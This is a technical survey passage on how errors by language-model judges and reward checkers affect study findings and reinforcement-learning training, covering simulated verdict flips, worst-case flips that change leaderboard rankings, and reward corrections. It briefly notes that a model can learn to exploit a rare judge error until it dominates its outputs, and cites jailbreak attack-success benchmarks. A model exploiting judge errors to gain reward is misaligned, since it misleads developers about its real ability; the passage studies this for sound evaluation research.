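Some judge errors can even help training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The preference for the best output grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, while the preference for the mediocre one grows 26 times as fast, at 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37. The model soon produces the mediocre output almost every time and learns very slowly from then on. If a judge wrongly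 gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, only the best output would have an above-average reward, and the model would learn to produce it without first settling on the mediocre one.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a single prompt. It also requires an output of intermediate value, so it does not show that wrongly rejecting fully correct answers helps.

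The idea was tested by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a difference in initial difficulty does not determine which reward is better.

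The theory also implies that wrong rewards for very rare outputs have little effect, but this guarantee covers only a limited training time. For it to hold over a longer run, the output must be rarer at the start, and the required initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time. An exploitable error that a model seldom triggers before training can therefore come to dominate the model's outputs in a long run, even if it is harmless in a short one.

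If the effect of an error depends on the model being trained, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set should be a poor guide to how well it trains a model. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with the resulting improvement. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores ranking errors when training is unlikely to make the overrated response more probable. This version usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations for both measures stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. The "true" rewards came from another reward model, whose errors may partly explain the weak correlations.

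## Simulated judge errors in finished studies

The formulas in the last two sections describe simple quantities, such as a success rate. A finished study may rest on something more complicated, such as a trend over a conversation or a correlation across 27 models. Its researchers can still test how well a result tolerates judge error, by adding errors to the recorded verdicts and running the analysis again:

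1. State each finding so that it is either true or false of a set of verdicts, such as "system A scores higher than system B".
2. Choose an error rate and flip each recorded verdict with that probability, independently of the others.
3. Rerun the whole analysis and note which findings still hold.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, then do the same at other error rates.

A finding's *survival rate* is the share of reruns in which it holds. Its *breakdown rate* is the error rate at which it stops holding.

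Suppose a judge accepts 900 of system A's 1,000 outputs and 850 of system B's. If researchers flip a random 10% of all verdicts, A loses about 90 acceptances and gains 10, while B loses 85 and gains 15, so A's lead shrinks from 50 outputs to about 40. If they flip 10% of A's verdicts and leave B's alone, A falls about 30 behind, even though they flipped half as many verdicts.

| Verdicts flipped | A's average score | B's average score | Reruns in which A leads |
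| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 85% | |
| 10% of both systems' | 82% | 78% | about 99.8% |
| 10% of A's only | 82% | 85% | under 0.1% |

Flipping verdicts at random at a rate e has the same effect as using a judge with a J of 1 − 2e, so it shrinks the average difference between two systems but can't reverse it unless e is above 50%. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect on treatment differences in medical studies. Flipping only A's verdicts creates differential error, the δ in the earlier comparison identity. Here δ is −8 points, which outweighs A's five-point lead.

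Individual reruns can still reverse a finding by chance. With 100 outputs per system instead of 1,000, A would lead in only about 80% of reruns. The share of reruns in which a finding survives random flips therefore mostly measures the size of the difference relative to the number of verdicts.

The recorded verdicts already contain the judge's real errors, so flipping some of them tests what would happen with a worse judge, not whether the current judge's errors produced the finding. In the earlier example of an old and a new version, the better version scored 2.6 points lower because of differential error. Flipping 10% of those verdicts would shrink the gap to about 2.1 points, and in a large study nearly every rerun would still rank the worse version higher.

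### Random flips in two published studies

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) studies who shapes the goals when people work with chatbots. It applies CoTrace, a series of language-model judges, to 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The judges split each conversation into actions, extract the requirements that the finished work must meet, and label which actions led to each requirement. They also label each action as shaping a goal or carrying it out.

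One of the researchers checked samples of this output and found that 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels were valid. Kim and colleagues used the mistakes to choose seven types of error to simulate, such as swapping an action's role, dropping a requirement or crediting the wrong speaker. In each trial, every labeled item received a random one of these errors with the chosen probability. They ran 300 trials at each rate up to 30%. The table gives the survival rates.

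| Finding | 5% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users do most of the goal shaping and models most of the execution | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Models do more of the shaping when goals are more specific | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Models do more of the shaping in technical tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Requirements that users create under a model's indirect influence grow during the conversation | 100% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

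Judge errors were unlikely to overturn the first finding. Users did 75% to 89% of the shaping and models did 96% to 99% of the execution, and a simulated error rate of 30% moved the models' shares by only 0.7 and 5.0 percentage points. The fourth finding is more sensitive to errors, but it still held in 98% of simulations with a 10% error rate, which is higher than the measured rates.

The audit also found errors biased in one direction. Six of the nine wrong influence labels credited the wrong party. In some of these cases, the judge gave the user the main credit when the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirements. Such errors inflate the users' share of the shaping, and randomly flipping labels does not remove that bias. With six in a sample of 184 labels, these errors are probably too rare to overturn the first finding, but they could matter more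 for a finding with a smaller margin.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 language models with harmful requests adapted to ten countries. The judge, GPT-5.2, counted an attack as successful if the model gave any harmful help, and it also identified irrelevant or incoherent replies. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with lower attack success tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent replies (correlation −0.810). Some of these models therefore looked safe only because they had failed to engage with the request.

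People agreed with the judge on 82.9% of 700 responses to the attacks. Choi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at the observed disagreement rates and at some higher rates. The average rank correlation (1 means an identical order) between the original and simulated model rankings was 0.933 to 0.975, depending on the setting. The correlation between attack success and empty replies averaged −0.806 and was stronger than −0.766 in every simulation.

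This stability comes partly from the test's design. If labels flip at the same rates for every model, the gaps between scores all shrink by the same factor, so rankings and correlations change only by chance. The scores themselves can still change a lot. Flipping 17% of labels would raise an attack success rate of 2.8% to about 19% and lower one of 98.8% to about 82%.

Choi and colleagues caution that their simulations don't rule out systematic bias, and their scores suggest that the judge's error rates differ between models. If the rates were the same for all models, every model's judged attack success rate would fall between the FPR and the TPR, apart from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2.8% and Mistral Large 3 scored 98.8%, so a shared FPR could be at most about 3% and a shared FNR at most about 1%. The judge would then disagree with people on at most 3% of responses, but it disagreed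 on 17.1%. Clear refusals and full compliance are probably easy to grade, so most of the errors would be on models that often give partial answers. Three leading models scored between 43% and 50%, and simulations with random flips provide little evidence about whether the judge ranked them correctly.

### Effects on reliability coefficients

Researchers without trusted labels sometimes borrow statistics from educational testing to describe how reliable a judge is. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested three of these statistics on answers whose correct verdicts were known from how the answers were built. The study used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, and each question had a checklist of ten statements. A program built each answer from a random subset of the statements and often replaced the missing ones with similar-looking sentences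 that made different claims.

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each statement was present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 85 of the 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) were wrong. It marked 10.4% of the absent statements as present and 0.1% of the present ones as absent.

The *Kuder–Richardson coefficient*, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist rank the answers consistently. It is

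KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²],

where K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that the judge marks as meeting item j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. If the items are unrelated, s² is about equal to the sum and KR-20 is near 0. If answers that meet one item tend to meet the others, s² is larger and KR-20 moves toward 1.

Zhu simulated 60 sets of answers for each combination of judge error and "spread", which measures how much the answers differ in quality. At a spread of 0, every answer has a 50% chance of containing each statement. At 0.8, that chance ranges from 10% for the worst answers to 90% for the best. The table gives the average KR-20.

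| Spread | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Random errors lower KR-20, but at realistic error rates the choice of answers matters more. For the same judge with a 4.72% error rate, KR-20 can range from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the answers. KR-20 is about the same for a judge with 20% errors on a varied set of answers as for one with 10% errors on a narrower set. Zhu found a similar pattern when simulating a judge that errs almost entirely by accepting absent statements.

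Simulating the judge's errors as independent random flips gave the wrong prediction for KR-20 in this study, even though the flips matched the judge's measured FPR and FNR. KR-20 was 0.523 on the correct verdicts and 0.522 on the judge's. When Zhu added random flips to the correct verdicts, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average, and only 1.7% of the simulations reached the judge's actual value. The judge's errors were instead clustered, with 46 of the 85 falling on three questions. Errors that occur together in the same answer can raise KR-20 by making the items look more consistent.

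The other two coefficients concern decisions to pass or fail an answer. The *dependability index*, Φ(λ), divides the average squared distance of the answers' underlying scores from the pass mark λ by the average squared distance of their observed scores from it. *Livingston–Lewis accuracy* treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a much larger pool and estimates how often an answer's result matches the one it would deserve on that pool. Neither coefficient measures the share of correct decisions, though both can look like it.

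| Statements needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), correct verdicts | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A perfect judge scores only 0.54 to 0.68 on Φ(λ), and at the two lower pass marks the flawed judge scores higher than it on both coefficients. This is probably because the flawed judge is lenient. Its false acceptances raise the average total from about 5.5 to 6.0, farther from a pass mark of 4 and closer to one of 7. Researchers who flip verdicts and track one of these coefficients could therefore see it improve as the judge gets worse. Zhu recommends reporting the judge's FPR and FNR against trusted labels, and giving any reliability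 coefficient alongside its value on the correct verdicts.

The bank has one judge and artificial answers, so the exact figures would differ elsewhere. The conclusion that these coefficients can't isolate the judge would still hold, because even a perfect judge gets low values.

### Worst-case flips

Researchers can also search for the fewest flipped verdicts that would overturn a finding, instead of flipping verdicts at random. Clinical researchers have long done something similar. *Fragility measures for typical cases* describes the *fragility index*, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a trial's result to lose statistical significance.

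Changing a few votes can change which model ranks first on a leaderboard, which combines many votes between pairs of answers into a score for each model. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that flipping three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 human votes changed the top model on a version of Chatbot Arena. On a version with language-model judges, it took six flips out of 49,938 votes, and on MT-Bench it took 46 out of 3,355. Up to 30 random changes hardly affected the overall rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, removed votes instead and found that rankings based on language-model judges were not systematically more fragile than those based on human judges.

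A leader that loses its place after three flipped votes was nearly tied with the runner-up, so the small number reflects how close the contest was more than how good the votes were. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the gap in the new order to exceed statistical uncertainty, it took 13 times as many changes on average.

Worst-case flips are more informative when researchers compare them with an audit. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) makes this comparison in a study of language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The errors came from a rule-based program that tags sentences, but the method would work equally well for a language-model judge. The program tagged 555 sentences as containing words such as "not", "most" or "only" in certain roles, and 2,558 as plain. People disagreed somewhat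 more about the first group, with an effect size of 0.284 on a scale where 0 means no difference and values below 0.147 count as negligible.

Choi checked 300 sentences by hand. About 11% of those tagged as marked were actually plain (upper confidence limit 16.2%), and under 1% of those tagged as plain were actually marked (upper confidence limit 3.5%). Choi then relabeled up to half of the sentences in each group. Random relabeling only pulled the effect toward zero. The worst-case version relabeled the most disputed marked sentences as plain, or the least disputed plain sentences as marked.

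| Sentences relabeled | Upper limit from the audit | Significance lost above | Effect negligible at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked only | 16.2% | 22% | 14% |
| Plain only | 3.5% | 5% | 3% |

With simulated errors at the audit's upper limits, the effect remained statistically significant, but its size was not robust. About 78 badly placed errors in either direction, among 3,113 sentences, would make the effect negligible. Choi followed a rule set in advance and weakened the claim from a robust effect to a small association of uncertain size.

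A worst-case test is strict because real errors are unlikely to fall on exactly the most damaging items. A finding that passes it at the audited rates also holds under systematic and differential error at those rates, provided the search finds the worst case. A finding that fails may still be right, but that depends on where the errors fall, which can't be determined from the error rate alone. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), simulated judges each agreed with people on 60% of comparisons between two models. Those that erred mostly on close contests ranked the models well, while those that erred on lopsided ones ranked them much worse.

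Systematic errors are sometimes no more harmful than random ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) simulated mistakes in sorting test questions by subject, at rates of up to 30%. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.956 for random mistakes and 0.960 for systematic ones. A misplaced question counts for every model, so these mistakes could do little to favor one model over another.

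### Choosing flip rates from an audit

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) notes that estimates based on a language model's labels are unbiased only if its errors are unrelated to the variables under study. Real errors often break this condition. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared statistical results based on language models' labels with those based on trusted labels. When the two led to different conclusions, the estimated effects differed significantly in 58% to 66% of cases, compared with 21% to 28% when the conclusions matched. Most wrong conclusions therefore came from a shifted estimate, and random flips around the recorded result would not reproduce that shift.

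An audit can make the flips more realistic by measuring the share of accepted outputs that are wrong and the share of rejected outputs that are correct. TPR and FPR are the wrong rates for flipping recorded verdicts because they are calculated over correct and wrong outputs, not accepted and rejected ones. For the lenient judge in the first section, 15 of 110 accepted outputs are wrong (13.6%) and 5 of 90 rejected outputs are correct (5.6%). Flipping accepted and rejected verdicts at those respective rates moves the average score from 55% to the true 50%. Flipping all verdicts at the judge's overall error rate of 10% moves it only to 54%.

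These shares change with the system, even when the judge's TPR and FPR do not. If the same judge grades a system that is right 90% of the time, only 1.7% of the judge's acceptances are wrong, but 35% of its rejections are. The audit should therefore measure the shares separately for each system in a comparison. This also lets the simulation include differential error.

Small audits give uncertain error rates. If 10 of 100 audited acceptances are wrong, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. Epidemiologists account for this uncertainty by drawing new error rates for each rerun from a range that the evidence supports. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* used one scenario with the same error rates for every group and two in which the rates could differ.

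If the audit is too small to estimate separate error rates for each system, the researcher can still calculate how much those rates would have to differ to overturn the finding. In the example of A and B, randomly flipping both systems' verdicts would erase A's lead on average only if the flip rate reached 50%. Randomly flipping 6.25% of A's verdicts alone would be enough, as would changing 5% of them from success to failure. An audit can't confirm that A is better unless it rules out that the judge wrongly accepted an extra 5% of A's outputs.

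If the audit finds that errors cluster, the flips should also cluster the same way. For a judge like Zhu's, that means flipping several verdicts on the same question together instead of scattering the same number across the whole study.

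## Training experiments with randomly flipped rewards

Researchers can test how judge errors affect training by adding errors to a real training run. They choose a task with a nearly perfect checker, such as arithmetic or short programs with good tests, and train a model on its verdicts. They then train the same starting model again with the same settings, except that software reverses a chosen share of the verdicts. Finally, they grade both trained models with the original checker and compare their accuracy to measure how much the errors reduced it.

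In this design the researchers know the error rates exactly. Because the flips are random, the model can't learn to cause or avoid them. The experiments therefore measure the effect of the error rate alone, and they don't measure the effect of errors that a model can learn to exploit.

Rad and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

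| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction of training in every setting, consistent with the training equation. In the last row, the verdicts were only slightly worse than chance, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the software made this worse. A failing model may write longer answers, and the software gives zero reward to any answer over the length limit, which adds false rejections and lowers J further.

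### Flipping whole questions or single answers

Software can flip verdicts one answer at a time or for all the answers to a question together. At the same error rate, these two methods affect GRPO differently because GRPO compares answers to the same question.

In the earlier example, a judge accepts two of eight answers, and the accepted answers get +1.73 while the rejected ones get −0.58. If the software reverses all eight verdicts, the same answers get −1.73 and +0.58, so the model takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction. If this happens on 10% of questions, the average signal is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or 80% of the clean signal. For a flip rate of e, the fraction is 1 − 2e.

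Suppose that all eight answers are wrong. Reversing every verdict gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question, just as it would if every verdict were correct. If the software instead flips each verdict independently with 10% probability, it has a 57% chance of accepting at least one of the eight. If it accepts only one, that answer gets +2.65, a stronger push than the correct answers got in the first example. Over many questions these pushes toward random wrong answers tend to cancel, but they make each training step less reliable.

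Flipping single answers also weakens the average signal more than flipping whole questions does, because it adds variation to the rewards and GRPO divides by their standard deviation. With large groups and a 10% flip rate, the signal is 80% of its value without flips when half the answers are correct, about 62% when 10% are correct, and about 26% when 99% are correct. With whole-question flips, it is 80% in all three cases.

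Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of flip on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests a program passes. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 problems, with 16 programs per problem, and tested them on 90 others.

At a flip rate of 10%, flips that affected all 16 programs in the same way lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points out of 100. Flips that affected programs separately lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but separate flips lowered the score more for both models, as expected.

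Plesner and colleagues then tried higher rates of whole-question flips on Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs at each rate. Late in training, the average drop in score was under 1 point at every rate up to 20%, 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true drop at that rate could be somewhat larger. The damage grew quickly above 30%, with the best score falling by 8.3 points at 40% and by 30.1 points at 50%.

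Even at a flip rate of 50%, where the verdicts carry no information, the best score was about 60, compared with 49 before training. The software did not flip the penalty for failing to produce a block of code, so the model could still learn from it. Some of the improvement at lower flip rates probably came from this penalty too.

Plesner and colleagues also redrew the flips each time a problem came up. A run of 260 steps with 48 problems per step visits each of the 374 problems about 33 times, so at a flip rate of 10%, each problem gets about three reversed verdicts and 30 correct ones. A real judge is more likely to make the same mistake on every visit. Their result is therefore good evidence that training can average out errors that change from visit to visit, but weak evidence about a judge that consistently misgrades some problems.

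The highest reported tolerance for flipped rewards is in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. When they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions, the model did not learn.

Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy still peaked above 70%. This makes the result with flipped rewards less impressive, because most of the rise from 5% doesn't require correct verdicts. The model could probably solve many of the problems already and needed only to adopt a better way of answering. If so, correct verdicts added at most about six points in this experiment, and the flips removed nearly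 four of them.

### Speed and end point

The training equation implies that random errors slow learning but don't change its end point, as long as J is positive and nothing holds the model near its starting point. The clearest support comes from Egashira and colleagues, who trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. In other runs, the researchers flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either correct or wrong answers. Those runs fell behind the perfect-checker run, then mostly caught up within 500 steps. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, which is that OLMo's final accuracy was lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

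In the runs by Rad and colleagues, the model trained with a J of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the clean run when training stopped. The runs don't show where longer training would have ended, and the researchers take no position on it.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, report much larger losses. They flipped verdicts on individual answers and trained five small models on GSM8K (school word problems) or MATH (competition problems). The table gives final accuracy.

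| Model and task | No flips | FPR 0.10, FNR 0.20 | FPR 0.30, FNR 0.40 | FPR 0.40, FNR 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% | |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% | |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% | |

The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. At the same error rates (0.30 and 0.40), Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, so error rates alone do not predict the loss well. Llama-3.2-3B also did better with more flips than with fewer, which suggests that chance shifts these results by a point or two.

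Gupta and Joshi propose that the training set-up explains the conflict. The runs by El Mansouri and colleagues all stopped after ten passes through the data, which may have been too soon for the noisy runs to catch up.

These runs also penalized moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for GRPO with a fixed penalty, any random error lowers the final success rate, which agrees with Rad and colleagues' extended equation. Longer training alone might therefore not have closed the gap.

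The third difference is *clipping*, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change the probability of an output. El Mansouri and colleagues removed it from their main runs. In a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring either of two common forms of clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy runs by about 6 to 7 points, while very tight clipping lowered it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that part of the reported loss may come from the lack of clipping. That may be right, but the test had no run with clean rewards. If clipping raised accuracy by the same amount in a clean run, the accuracy lost to the flips would be unchanged.

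*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026) tested whether more computing power could make up for a noisy judge. The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and increased the number of answers per question. Models trained with noisy rewards remained less accurate than those trained with clean rewards, and each increase in computing power improved accuracy less than the one before.

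This is a useful warning for developers, but it doesn't refute the training equation. According to the equation, which already describes very large groups of answers, a noisy judge still slows training. Sampling more answers makes each step less erratic but doesn't make the average step larger. Testing the end point would require training for longer with the group size fixed.

### Dependence on the model

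In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 training studies use a Qwen model, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters. The models in the random-flip experiments have only 0.5 to 9 billion.

Results from Qwen may not apply to other models. When Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards for Llama-3.1-8B, its performance collapsed, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. This may be partly because the model is hard to train. In the programming runs by Plesner and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B reached 65.8 and then fell to 50.5 by the end, even with clean rewards.

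Qwen models can also improve when the rewards contain no information. In one study in the survey, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause. One explanation is that clipping strengthens the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that the model's training data included the test problems, since it could reproduce the rest of the text for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Under either explanation, a Qwen model's high score on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that it learned from noisy verdicts.

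Few experiments have used other material. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and got best scores of 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% flips and 60.3% with 30% flips. The model scored 54.0% before training, so even clean rewards raised its score by only six points, and each setting was run only once.

### Which error does more harm

The studies disagree about whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm. When J was 0.3, Rad and colleagues found that a judge with only false rejections improved the model by 3.2 points, while one with only false acceptances improved it by 1.8. They warn developers that false acceptances are especially dangerous. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that accuracy fell faster as false rejections increased than as false acceptances did, and it recommends reducing false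 rejections first.

The difficulty of the tasks could explain this. Rad and colleagues used programming problems that the model solved 13% to 21% of the time. GSM8K is much easier, and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 74% on it in the clean run by El Mansouri and colleagues. The training equation predicts that false acceptances are more harmful when a model is weak, and that false rejections become more harmful as it improves. With 15% of answers correct and an error rate of 0.70, training should be about twice as fast when all the errors are false rejections. With 75% correct and an error rate of 0.20, it should be about 22% faster when they are all false acceptances.

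Both findings could therefore be right for their own tasks. The exception in the arithmetic runs also fits this explanation, since OLMo reached 90% accuracy unless the checker rejected half of its correct answers. A direct test would apply both kinds of error to the same model on an easy and a hard problem set.

With real judges, a higher J does not always produce a better model. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models on GSM8K with two reward models as judges. One was AceMath-7B-RM, the strict judge from the audits, with a J of 0.59. The other, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had an FPR of 0.22 and an FNR of 0.32, for a J of 0.46. AceMath also had almost no false acceptances, but it produced the worse model in all three comparisons, by 1.7, 4.1 and 11.5 points.

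The training equation predicts the opposite for random errors at these rates. False rejections may do more harm than the equation predicts, or the rates may be misleading because the wrong solutions in the audit were artificial. A real judge's errors are also not random.

Plesner and colleagues trained a model under 25 combinations of FPR and FNR, but their experiment can't show which error is worse because their software applied each error to a whole question. One random draw decided whether to reject every correct answer, and another decided whether to accept every wrong one. If only one of these happened, all the answers got the same verdict and the model learned nothing from that question. If both happened, the verdicts were reversed. Swapping the FPR and FNR doesn't change the probability of each outcome, so any difference between the two settings is due to chance. The researchers point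 this out and draw no conclusion about which error is worse.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that both kinds of error can harm training on code, and that some runs settled early at a lower accuracy or collapsed. The errors came from faulty tests attached to particular problems, so the damage may depend more on how the errors were distributed than on how often they occurred.

### Correcting the rewards

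A developer who knows the judge's error rates can adjust the rewards to allow for them. The *backward correction* replaces each verdict, 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single answer. With an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20, J is 0.70, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.90 / 0.70, or +1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.10 / 0.70, or −0.14. A correct answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.80 × 1.29 − 0.20 × 0.14 = 1, the same as a perfect judge would give. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.10 × 1.29 − 0.90 × 0.14 = 0, which also matches a perfect judge.

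In ordinary GRPO this has no effect. Subtracting the group's average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use the correction mainly with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For GRPO itself, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect judge's rewards would have. The square of that estimate is

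variance of corrected rewards − [r × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − r) × FPR × (1 − FPR)] / J²,

where r is the group's average corrected reward. The subtracted part is the variation that comes from the judge's errors. With only five answers per question, the result can be negative by chance, so the software sets a minimum.

The table gives final accuracy with Dr. GRPO. APPS is a set of programming problems, and its judge, RM-Mistral-7B, accepted 53% of wrong programs.

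| Model and task | Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Random flips, J = 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Random flips, J = 0.7 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

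The correction helped in every row, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. In Dr. GRPO it multiplies every reward difference by the same number, 1 / J. A developer could get the same run by giving the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe an earlier correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

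Some of the gains may also be due to chance. With random flips, the Llama model trained with the correction scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained on clean rewards, although the correction can at best restore the clean signal on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also helps the model generalize.

Their GRPO runs give an idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. By their own algebra, correcting the reward without adjusting the standard deviation should leave GRPO unchanged, but in two comparisons with real reward models it changed accuracy by −3.7 and +0.8 points. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same comparisons, and both gains are smaller than the 3.7-point difference between runs that should have been equivalent.

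The correction also requires labels. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training questions, which gave them about 747 correct and 747 wrong solutions. By their formula, this gives 95% confidence that the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value. Estimating J to within 10% of its value with the same confidence would take about 1,400 solutions of each kind when J is 0.8 and about 22,000 when it is 0.2. These are worst-case figures, and a moderate error in the estimate does limited harm because it only makes the training steps somewhat too large or too small.

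The *forward correction* requires only the FNR. Cai and others developed it alongside a backward correction, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, explain that the two methods change either the rewards or the weights on the model's updates. One set of weights that works without the FPR is

accepted answer: FNR; rejected answer: −TPR.

A correct answer then has an average weight of TPR × FNR − FNR × TPR, which is 0. A wrong answer has an average weight of FPR × FNR − (1 − FPR) × TPR, which simplifies to −J. On average, wrong answers become less likely and correct answers contribute nothing to the update, so the share of correct answers rises, and the FPR affects only how fast it rises.

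The forward correction suits rule checkers, whose errors are mostly false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and others estimated the FNR during training by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small language model. When the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real judges, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule checker's uncorrected rewards. Both the forward and backward corrections must be applied after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

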